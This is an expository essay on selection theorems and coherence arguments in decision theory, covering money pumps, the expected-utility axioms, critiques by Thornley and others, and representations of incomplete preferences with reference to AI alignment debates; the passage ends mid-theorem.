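# Selection theorems for agents: what follows when preferences are not fixed, complete or path-independent

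## Preferences, utility functions and selection theorems

A selection theorem describes which kinds of agent a selection process favours in a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, competition between traders, or the training of a machine-learning system. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, an animal, a company or a program. The best-known selection theorems come from decision theory, the study of how beliefs, desires and choices fit together. Their usual conclusion is that an agent which never loses by its own standards acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The arguments usually assume that the agent's preferences do not change, do not depend on how it reached its situation, and rank every pair of options. Most people's preferences violate at least one of these assumptions.

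### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is an agent's comparison of two options. Decision theorists usually start from weak preference and define the other relations in terms of it. An agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y) if it considers X at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and it is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y, which is different from indifference.

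A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent likes better. If the agent can rank a finite set of options from best to worst, ties allowed, then such numbers always exist, and any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well. This makes them useless for averaging, because the choice of numbers can change which average is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, averaging 3, and another has 0 and 5, averaging 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's 3.

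To measure how far apart two options are, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries, which are options that give each of several outcomes a stated probability. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. The chances in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is therefore at 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and at 4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but her preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between options.

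The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

For the holiday lottery this gives 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same number as Bangkok. But the calculation takes for granted that she values a lottery at its average, and it isn't obvious that she should. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly what her preferences have to be like for this to be legitimate. They need four axioms:

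1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
2. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
3. Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z in the agent's ranking, the agent is indifferent between Y and some lottery over X and Z.
4. Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, then putting X in place of Y as one prize in a lottery never makes that lottery worse in its eyes.

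The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences. The agent need not calculate anything or store a utility function. The theorem also gives no reason to have preferences with this pattern.

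### Dominated strategies and the dean's contracts

The usual reason given for obeying the expected utility axioms is that breaking them can leave an agent worse off. A dominated strategy is one that does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. A coherence argument is an argument that any agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The standard coherence argument uses a money pump, which is a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free.

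*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a job negotiation in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers her pay by only $500. She also prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to her than the difference in rank, so her preferences are cyclic.

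She starts with contract A. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, then $20 to exchange C for B, then $20 to exchange B for A. She wanted every trade, but she now holds the contract she started with and has $60 less, and the dean can offer her C again. Refusing all his offers would have left her with the same contract and the $60, so her strategy is dominated.

The trick works only if she prefers each contract by some margin, so that a small enough fee doesn't put her off. Gustafsson calls an option a souring of another if it is the same except for a small loss, and a sweetening if it is the same except for a small gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) likewise requires that the goods can be combined with something like money, and that for every swap the agent wants, she would pay some non-zero sum, however much she has already paid.

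This version of the story is weaker than it looks, because a candidate who knows the dean's plan can reason backwards from the last offer. Suppose he will make those three offers and stop as soon as she refuses one. At the third offer, she would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with A and $60 down, while refusing it means finishing with C and $20 down, which she prefers. So she will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she sees the first offer as a choice between keeping A and getting C for $20, and she takes C. She has paid once, for something she prefers to what she had, so she has not been money-pumped.

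Gustafsson repairs the money pump by putting the payment first. In a version with the same contracts, the dean first offers to let her keep A and end the meeting for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that too, he offers to exchange A for C. Reasoning backwards, she would accept C at the last step. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A minus the fee, and since she prefers A to B by more than the fee, she pays. Although she foresaw every step, she has paid for a contract that she could have kept by refusing all three offers. This is a forcing money pump, because her preferences require the losing step rather than merely permit it.

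One reply is that paying for A when A was free is a worse outcome than simply having A with a little less money, bad enough that she would rather have B. Gustafsson answers that if agents may distinguish between outcomes as finely as they like, any sequence of choices counts as rational under the axioms. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference, and he argues that this difference does not qualify.

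He thinks arguments in this style succeed for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but that for Continuity there is only something close to a money pump. He does not try to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. Whether anyone will ever meet such a dean is irrelevant to him, because he thinks a person's rationality cannot depend on which situations she happens to face.

That position is fine for a theory of rationality, but it is incomplete as an account of what sort of agents evolution or a market will produce, because a trader only goes bankrupt from losses that actually happen.

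### Wentworth's programme

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth proposed a research programme around this second question. His motive was AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He argued that researchers did not yet know what kind of mathematical object a goal is, in a human or a trained system, and that studying what selection favours is one way to find out. He uses "selection theorem" for any result about which agent "type signatures" a process like natural selection, machine-learning training or the pursuit of profit will select for in some broad class of environments.

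The term comes from programming, where a function's type signature is the kind of data that goes in and the kind that comes out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same signature, a number in and a number out. For an agent, Wentworth breaks the signature into three parts:

- Representation: what the agent's main components are, and what sort of mathematical object describes each of them.
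- Interfaces: what passes between those components, and between them and the environment.
- Embedding: how this abstract description relates to the physical or low-level system that implements the agent.

A selection theorem typically assumes some parts of the signature and derives others. For example, on Wentworth's account, the coherence theorems represent an agent as a utility function plus a probability distribution. The interfaces are bets, whose outcomes come ready-made from the environment. Observations update the probabilities, and the agent outputs actions. The embedding is limited, since the agent interacts with the world only through the specified bets, and the utility function matches the system only in the sense that the system behaves as if it had one.

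*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a 2022 introduction to Wentworth's ideas, illustrates selection with floor-cleaning robots. One prototype prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers an unpolished one, so it spends the day applying polish and removing it. Another has the wrong interface and outputs English instructions instead of motor commands, so it stands next to the mop repeating "pick up mop". A designer who keeps whichever prototypes clean best will discard both, and after enough rounds the surviving robots will share some structure. A selection theorem would be a proof of what that structure is.

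Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve a designer, though, and the example of the dean's office doesn't involve a population of competing professors. Wentworth still counts coherence results as selection theorems. He argues that a theorem need not mention selection if it describes what the best strategies have in common. If every strategy outside a certain class is dominated by some other strategy, one would expect selection to favor the dominating strategy, all else equal.

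That claim depends heavily on "all else equal". In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, who was summarising it for his *Alignment Newsletter*, argued that coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that there is some money-like resource which the agent does not value for its own sake. Without such an assumption, it is hard to say what counts as a loss, since an observer could always suppose that the candidate enjoys giving $20 notes to deans. *Understanding Selection Theorems* makes the related criticism that the resource has to be put into the theorems by hand. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful label for biologists, but it is not a physical quantity that one could find in the environment.

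### Static, path-independent, complete

Wentworth wrote in *Selection Theorems* that the assumptions of coherence theorems are not quite the right form for real-world agents. In January 2023, a mostly enthusiastic review of the post by the LessWrong user DragonGod criticised coherence theorems more specifically, for assuming that preferences are static, path-independent and complete. DragonGod used this as a cautionary example of starting from the wrong preconditions. The review's central objection to the programme was that "agent" is too narrow a category, since some powerful systems, such as language models that have only been pretrained, do not fit it well.

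Static preferences do not change with time. Suppose a man would choose a flat above a nightclub over a house in a village at twenty, but would choose the house at forty. His preferences are not static if his tastes have changed. But if he has only learned how loud the nightclub is, his beliefs have changed and his preferences over final outcomes may have stayed the same.

Preferences are path-independent when they do not depend on how the agent came to face its present options. DragonGod also describes this as the absence of any internal state that affects what the agent prefers. Suppose a woman inherits one of two very similar watches and will not swap it for the other, but would have been just as unwilling to swap if she had inherited the other one. Her preference depends on which watch she inherited, even though her options are the same in both cases and her tastes need not change over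 time. A theorist can restore path-independence by describing the outcomes as "the watch I inherited" and "the watch I didn't", and this distinction, unlike the one in the dean's office, seems to be one that a rational person may care about.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. In Gustafsson's example of a violation, someone choosing between an apple and an orange neither prefers one nor is indifferent. We can tell they aren't indifferent because a slightly better apple would not make them prefer the apple. Whether such cases are possible depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify an agent's preferences with its choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences are then automatically complete, because the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains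 the choice, and an agent can pick an orange without having made any such judgement.

DragonGod objected that these assumptions fit neither humans nor some systems that are relatively hard to exploit, such as financial markets. Markets are the bigger problem for expected utility theory. Its defenders can call a human who violates the assumptions irrational, but that is much harder to say about a system that nobody can reliably take money from.

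Wentworth made a similar point about humans in 2021, in his exchange with Shah. He wrote that humans have no utility function. The argument that they must maximise expected utility is that evolution selects for agents that avoid dominated strategies, and such agents maximise expected utility. Wentworth accepted the form of this argument, but wrote that the current theorems tacitly make assumptions "too strong to apply to humans". In the revised summary, Shah included the point about internal state for humans, but still suggested that machine-learning training might well produce expected-utility maximisers. Wentworth replied that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often have internal state too.

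## Where coherence arguments use the three assumptions

People often put the coherence argument in a single sentence: advanced agents will not do things that are bad by their own standards, so they will maximise expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructed a longer version in numbered steps. On that version, coherence makes advanced AI "goal-directed", meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. There are several ways to divide the argument up, but five steps are enough to show where static, path-independent and complete preferences come in:

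1. An agent has preferences over outcomes, and these determine which strategies are dominated.
2. If the preferences violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is some series of offers in which the agent will follow a dominated strategy.
3. Advanced agents do not follow dominated strategies.
4. So the preferences of advanced agents satisfy the axioms.
5. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, advanced agents therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility.

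Step 1 relies on preferences being static. Suppose a man sells a house to buy a flat, and later pays to get the house back. If his tastes changed in between, there is no single set of preferences by which to judge his trades.

Step 2 assumes path-independence. Showing that an agent will take the losing offers requires predicting its choices, usually by asking which of the remaining options it prefers. This doesn't work for the woman with the inherited watch unless the watch's history counts as part of the option.

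Completeness is one of the axioms, so step 5 fails without it. Some of the arguments for step 2 also use it, since they need the agent either to prefer one option or to be indifferent at points where it might do neither.

Another gap between steps 3 and 4 is that, as Grace acknowledges, the situations in which an agent would lose out may never arise. Step 4 therefore follows only if advanced agents would avoid dominated strategies in every possible series of offers.

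### The theorems usually cited

Nobody disputes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on step 2. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited in support of the coherence argument. The table lists them.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion | Does it mention dominated strategies? |
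|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | The preferences match expected utility for some utility function | No |
| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results satisfy a longer list of axioms, including completeness and transitivity | The preferences match expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities, both derived from the preferences | No |
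| Bolker–Jeffrey | A complete and transitive ranking of propositions, such as "I take the job", satisfies some further axioms | The ranking matches expected utility, again with probabilities derived from the preferences | No |
| Dutch book | An agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees it a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Yes, but the conclusion is only about beliefs |
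| Cox | Degrees of belief obey certain rules of consistency | They behave like probabilities | No |
| Complete class | The agent has complete and transitive preferences over what its actions lead to in each possible state of the world | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance | Yes |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's, and Bolker and Jeffrey's are representation theorems. They give conditions under which a utility function exists, but they do not show whether an agent that fails the conditions will lose anything. They also apply only to an agent's preferences at one moment, so someone could satisfy all the axioms on both Monday and Tuesday with a different utility function each day.

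The Dutch book argument does involve a loss. If someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't, she will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She has then spent £1.20 to get £1. But someone with consistent beliefs could still have cyclic preferences over the dean's contracts, because the argument places no constraint on what she wants. The version of the argument about how beliefs should change with evidence has the same limitation.

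The remaining theorem, the complete class theorem, does connect dominance with expected utility. Thornley objects that it assumes completeness and transitivity and so cannot show that an agent without them would follow a dominated strategy.

### Is the dispute about a word?

Thornley argues that none of these is a coherence theorem, which he defines as a theorem stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity.

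Much of the discussion under the post was about the title. One commenter compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem (a famous result about the limits of voting rules) do not always hold. Another preferred a looser definition, which counts any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, you have that kind of consistency" as a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition from earlier authors. He added that the argument still fails under the looser definition, because the theorems that meet it do not support the argument's first premise, that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies.

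A more substantive reply tried to supply the missing theorem. The commenter proposed to establish transitivity with a three-penny money pump, establish completeness by swapping unranked goods in whatever direction suits the exploiter, and then apply the complete class theorem. But Thornley thinks an agent with gaps in its preferences does not have to go along with such swaps.

Thornley is right about the theorems in the table, but he overstates the contrast when he writes that theorems can be proved without substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments need them. Anyone can turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by moving its assumptions into an "if" clause: if an agent knows all the offers in advance, considers only what it can still get, and so on, then cyclic preferences will cost it money. The theorem's relevance to advanced agents depends on whether they meet these conditions.

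### What Gustafsson assumes

*Money-Pump Arguments* carefully lists the assumptions behind its arguments. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each series of offers. He also assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational status of the options at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, so earlier offers, missed opportunities and abandoned plans make no difference.

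His money pump for independence shows how much the argument depends on this. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since she now risks getting nothing either way. This violates independence, because each option in the second pair is a 2/3 chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 1/3 chance of getting nothing.

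Now suppose she has a ticket that gives her a 2/3 chance of reaching a coin toss that pays $3 million on heads, so her overall chance of $3 million is 1/3. If she reaches the toss, an exploiter will offer her $1 million in exchange for it, and she knows she would accept. In effect, she has a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a 1/3 chance of $3 million. So when the exploiter offers at the start to withdraw his later offer for a small fee, she pays him. She could have kept her 1/3 chance of $3 million for free by turning down the $1 million.

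Under decision-tree separability, rationality cannot require her to decide at the start to refuse the million and then refuse it. Once she reaches the toss, her only options are the toss and the million, and she prefers the million.

Under the principle, Gustafsson's agents may remember every offer they have had, but he denies that these memories can make a choice rational or irrational when the remaining options are the same. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore goes a little too far in taking the principle to mean that the agent has no memory. The effect on behaviour is similar, though, because an agent that chooses as Gustafsson recommends never uses its memory to stick to a plan.

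Gustafsson assumes separability until the seventh section of his book, where he argues against several forms of resolute choice. Choosing resolutely means sticking to a plan even when one would have chosen differently without it. If the woman sticks to her plan while still preferring the million, she chooses against her own preference. He thinks this is irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. If the plan somehow makes her unable to accept the million, then at the start she had an extra option, to bind herself. That option belongs in the description of the problem, and the exploiter could attach a penalty to it.

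She might instead revise her preferences, so that when she reaches the toss she actually prefers it to the million. Gustafsson counts this in favour of his argument, because she had to give up her original preferences to avoid being exploited. This is reasonable as an argument about rationality, but selection might favour an agent that changes its preferences at the right moment, since it keeps its money.

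He also considers agents that follow a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. This policy would not protect agents with cyclic preferences, but he accepts that if rationality required it, his argument for completeness would fail. He replies that if an agent does not prefer the planned option, it is not irrational to choose the other one.

### Why completeness comes first

Gustafsson argues for completeness before transitivity, then relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. The dependence is easiest to see with transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump works only against cycles of strict preference, which are not the only way to violate transitivity.

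Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and likes her coffee sweet. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can between one and three. So she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle of strict preference to exploit.

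One of Gustafsson's methods creates a cycle by making some options slightly worse. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a penny, and three cost twopence, which she would pay because three taste better than one. She now prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same and one is cheaper. She prefers two to three for the same reason, and still prefers three to one. Her preferences are now cyclic, so an exploiter can money-pump her in the usual way.

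The trick depends on her being indifferent, so that a penny is enough to give her a preference. If she instead had a preferential gap between one lump and two, a penny might not give her a preference, and then there would be no cycle. Gustafsson can ignore this case only because he thinks he has already shown that preferential gaps are irrational.

Thornley infers that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps have established none of the other three axioms. This is correct for the axioms in the form that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. But money pumps can support some weaker principles without assuming completeness. Gustafsson's arguments against cyclic preferences do not use it, and neither does the money pump with the coin toss, which supports a weaker version of independence: someone who prefers X to Y should not prefer a lottery containing Y to the same lottery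 with X in its place. An agent could satisfy these weaker principles and still have no utility function that represents its preferences.

### Refusing to guess a number

Even if an agent's preferences are static and its ranking of outcomes is complete, avoiding dominated strategies is not enough to make it an expected-utility maximiser. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a response to Thornley's post, states the contrary claim as a precise conjecture and refutes it.

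The conjecture is that, in games where a single player makes an infinite series of moves and may be uncertain about some hidden facts, every strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever the hidden facts are, and better in at least one case. A strategy maximises expected utility if, for some probabilities of the hidden facts and some utility function that respects the player's preferences, no other strategy has higher expected utility.

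In the counterexample, the hidden fact is a whole number. The player can refuse to play and get the middle outcome, or she can choose a number by adding one each turn until she stops. If her number matches the hidden one, she gets the worst outcome. Otherwise, she gets the best. The game fixes only the order of the outcomes, so the worst could be death and the best could be a cookie.

No strategy dominates refusing, because whichever number she picks might turn out to be the hidden one. But refusing does not maximise expected utility either. Let g be the utility she gains by winning rather than refusing, and let l be the utility she loses by losing rather than refusing. If the hidden number is n with probability pₙ, then picking n instead of refusing changes her expected utility by

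(1 − pₙ)·g − pₙ·l

This is positive whenever pₙ is less than g/(g + l). Since the probabilities of infinitely many numbers add up to 1, infinitely many of them must be smaller than this. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, she needs a number with a probability below one in 1,000,001. So for any probabilities and any utility function that respects the order of the outcomes, some guess is better than refusing.

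The example depends on there being infinitely many numbers. Suppose instead that the hidden number and her guess must both be between 1 and 10, and that she gives each number a probability of 1/10. If losing is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, no guess is better than refusing, so refusing maximises expected utility. With infinitely many numbers, she cannot give each the same probability, because the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero.

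The counterexample also excludes random guesses. If the player could pick a number at random from the first thousand, she would lose at most one time in a thousand, whatever the hidden number was. For any fixed g and l, random guessing from a large enough range would have higher expected utility than refusing for every hidden number, so refusing would be dominated. One commenter made the related complaint that a player who turns down every bet because she might lose is passing up free money. The reply was that the theorem was supposed to prove that she should care about the odds, so it cannot assume this.

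That reply is fair, but it also shows that the counterexample challenges continuity, since someone who would refuse to risk her life for a cookie at any odds violates that axiom. Gustafsson gives almost the same example, of a person who will not accept any chance of sudden death to get two candy bars instead of one. He objects to such preferences because she would pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk. This is not a full money pump, because she gets a little safety for her money.

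*Let's look for coherence theorems* reports that the conjecture does hold for games in which only the first move matters, as an application of the complete class theorem. It leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of moves. The one-move result must need some further limit on the options or the hidden facts, because the counterexample becomes a one-move game if the player writes her number on a slip of paper.

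In a finite one-move game with a complete ranking of outcomes, an option is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities. But this may be of little help in predicting what the player will do. In the game with ten numbers, refusing and every possible guess are undominated, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them.

Without completeness, the result fails even in very small cases. Suppose a woman has a preferential gap between apples and oranges, and making either fruit slightly larger does not close it. She has a ticket for an apple if a fair coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails. She can exchange it for a ticket for a larger orange on heads and an ordinary orange on tails, or for a ticket for an ordinary apple on heads and a larger apple on tails. Neither exchange dominates keeping her ticket, because each swaps one kind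 of fruit for the other on one of the coin's two outcomes.

But no utility function that respects her preferences makes keeping the ticket the best choice. Her ticket is at least as good as the one with the larger orange only if an apple has at least as much utility as a larger orange, and therefore more than an ordinary orange. By the same reasoning, her ticket is at least as good as the one with the larger apple only if an orange has more utility than an apple, which contradicts the first condition.

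## Incomplete preferences and how to represent them

An agent with a preferential gap between two options neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A gap looks much like indifference from the outside, because the agent might pick either option in both cases. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley tells them apart by making one option slightly better or worse.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between two pots, each containing ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to one pot will make her prefer it, and removing a bill will make her prefer the other. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Then she was not indifferent between the egg and the album. If she had been, she should prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, because she prefers it to the egg alone. A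 large enough sweetening, such as ten million dollars, might still make her prefer the egg.

The test relies on transitivity, so it fails for the coffee drinker from the previous section, who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. Adding two lumps to a one-lump cup makes a three-lump cup, which she prefers to the one-lump cup but not to a two-lump cup. The sweetening test would therefore mistake her indifference between the one-lump and two-lump cups for a gap.

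The test also doesn't distinguish a gap, where there is no hidden preference to find, from a preference the person hasn't noticed. If the woman would grab the album from a burning house without hesitating, perhaps she preferred it all along and didn't know. Until she finds out, an extra dollar won't help her decide, just as it wouldn't if she had a gap.

Attachment to what one already owns can also look like a preferential gap. Someone attached to her inherited watch may refuse to swap it for a similar watch plus a dollar. To tell attachment from a gap, one can offer her a choice between the watches before she owns either. If an extra dollar then determines which she chooses, she was indifferent between the watches and only attached to the one she had.

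### Can it be rational to have a gap?

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, accepted that people violate the other axioms of expected utility in practice, but completeness was the only one he found hard to accept even as an ideal. He imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the chances are reversed, but declines to name the exact break-even point. Aumann doubted that rationality requires an answer, especially when the options are very complicated or will never come up. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern as also finding it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate idealisation.

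The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that gaps can remain after a full comparison, so they need not come from laziness or lack of time. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad painter, and we can imagine the painter improving in small steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. She thinks no single small step could make the painter impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared. But they aren't equally creative, because a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. Chang calls this relation parity, and counts it as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. A person whose preferences follow such comparisons has a preferential gap, since she weakly prefers neither option.

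The main rival account is John Broome's, which treats apparent gaps as cases of vagueness, like the question of how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. Suppose someone adds dollars to the egg until it is clearly better than the album. It would be odd if a real gap ended at exactly $4,317, so presumably its end is blurred, and for some amounts it is false that the album is better but indeterminate whether the egg is. Broome holds that if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. On this principle, the egg is better in all the blurred cases, so a real gap would have to end at an exact dollar amount. He concludes that there is no gap, only a range in which it is indeterminate which is better.

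The argument depends mostly on that principle, which turns the lack of a definite answer into a definite answer. A defender of gaps can reject it, or accept that gaps have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. The dispute has limited bearing on the mathematics, because a common theory of vagueness has the same structure as the representations of incomplete preferences below. A vague comparison can be made precise in many ways, each of which gives a complete ranking, and on this theory the egg is definitely better only if it ranks higher in all of them.

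### Three options that no utility function fits

Giving two options the same utility fails to represent a gap between them, as Wentworth and Lorell (2023) show in *Why Not Subagents?*. Suppose an agent prefers B to A and does not rank a third option, C, against either. If unranked options had equal utility, A and B would both have the same utility as C, and so the same utility as each other, even though the agent prefers B.

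They call this pattern strong incompleteness. In their example, two people share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The woman with the egg also fits the pattern if A is the egg, B is the egg with a dollar, and C is the album.

Without strong incompleteness, equal utilities can represent a lack of preference, at least for a finite set of options. If the agent ranks neither X against Y nor Y against Z, it cannot rank X against Z, because a preference between X and Z with Y unranked against both would be strong incompleteness. Its options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups. Between any two groups, these preferences all point the same way. Suppose the agent prefers s to t, and s′ is in the same group as s. If it preferred t to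 s′, then by transitivity it would prefer s to s′, which is impossible inside a group. So it prefers s′ to t, and one can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

This exception matters little in practice when money is available. If an agent likes dollars and can add a dollar to one of its options, either it will prefer the sweetened option, which means it was effectively indifferent, or it won't, which means its preferences are strongly incomplete.

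### From weak utility to a unanimous committee

Wentworth had proposed a way to represent gaps four years earlier, in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is a diner choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. The diner prefers any topping to none, and both toppings to either alone, but does not rank pepperoni against mushroom.

We can draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza that the diner prefers to it. Because the arrows never form a loop, we can write the pizzas in a line with every arrow pointing forward, which programmers call a topological sort. We then number the pizzas by their position in the line: cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both toppings 3. Wentworth calls this numbering a weak utility function. If the diner prefers one pizza to another, the preferred one has the higher number, but a higher number does not imply a preference.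 Numbering mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2 would be equally correct.

Each numbering contains a preference that the diner doesn't have. But the two numberings put pepperoni and mushroom in opposite orders and every other pair in the same order, so the diner's preferences are exactly the ones that both numberings share.

This method works for any finite set of options, provided the preferences are transitive and contain no cycles. If the agent does not rank X against Y, adding an arrow from Y to X cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would need an existing path from X to Y, which by transitivity would mean that the agent already prefers Y to X. So at least one sort puts X ahead, and by the same argument another puts Y ahead. The only rankings shared by all the sorts are therefore the agent's own preferences.

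Wentworth describes this as a committee that accepts a change only if no member is made worse off. For the pizzas, he uses one member who cares only about pepperoni and another who cares only about mushrooms. If each gives a pizza 1 for having the right topping and 0 otherwise, the four pizzas form a square, with the pepperoni-lover's utility first in each pair:

| | No pepperoni | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
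| **Mushroom** | mushroom (0, 1) | both (1, 1) |
| **No mushroom** | cheese (0, 0) | pepperoni (1, 0) |

The committee will agree to any move that goes right, up, or both. Switching from mushroom to pepperoni goes right and down, so the mushroom-lover vetoes it, and the pepperoni-lover vetoes the reverse. A single member could not produce this pattern, because they would have to favour one topping or be happy to swap in both directions. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce it, which here is two.

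The committee grows with the number of toppings. Suppose there are ten toppings, and a diner always prefers adding toppings but does not rank two pizzas when each has a topping the other lacks. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pizzas, but ten members are enough, each wanting a different topping. Nine are too few, because each topping requires a different member. The diner does not rank a pizza with only olives against one with everything except olives, so some member must prefer the one with only olives. Likewise, some member must prefer only ham to everything except ham. If one member had both preferences, they would form a cycle. That member would prefer only olives to everything except olives, which includes ham and so is at least as good as only ham. It would also prefer only ham to everything except ham, which includes olives and so is at least as good as only olives.

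Ten members is few for 1,024 options, but the committee still needs ten if the menu contains only the 20 pizzas in this argument, which is one member for every two options. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members. One reader of the post pointed out that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so a committee that grew much faster than the logarithm of the number of states could have more members than there are atoms. Another replied that human preferences aren't a random sample of all possible preferences, and probably depend on a fairly small number of features of the world. This seems right, but it means the size of the committee is an empirical question.

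Wentworth interprets the diner's gap as a preference for whichever pizza it already has. This goes beyond the definition, since an agent with a gap may be willing to swap. He reads it this way partly because he also uses committees to model systems with hidden state. The interpretation leaves open what the diner will do if it has no pizza yet, as another reader noted. Wentworth answered that the preferences do not settle this and that it depends on the system's internal structure. The veto rule can also lead the committee to follow a dominated strategy, as Thornley argued in a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*.

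### Lotteries and sets of utility functions

The numbers in the square say nothing about lotteries until someone decides what the distances between them mean. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that a theory without completeness would have a many-dimensional utility, but they did not develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem that one would hope for. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive, and it weakly prefers every lottery to itself. Then they satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

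p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every utility function in U

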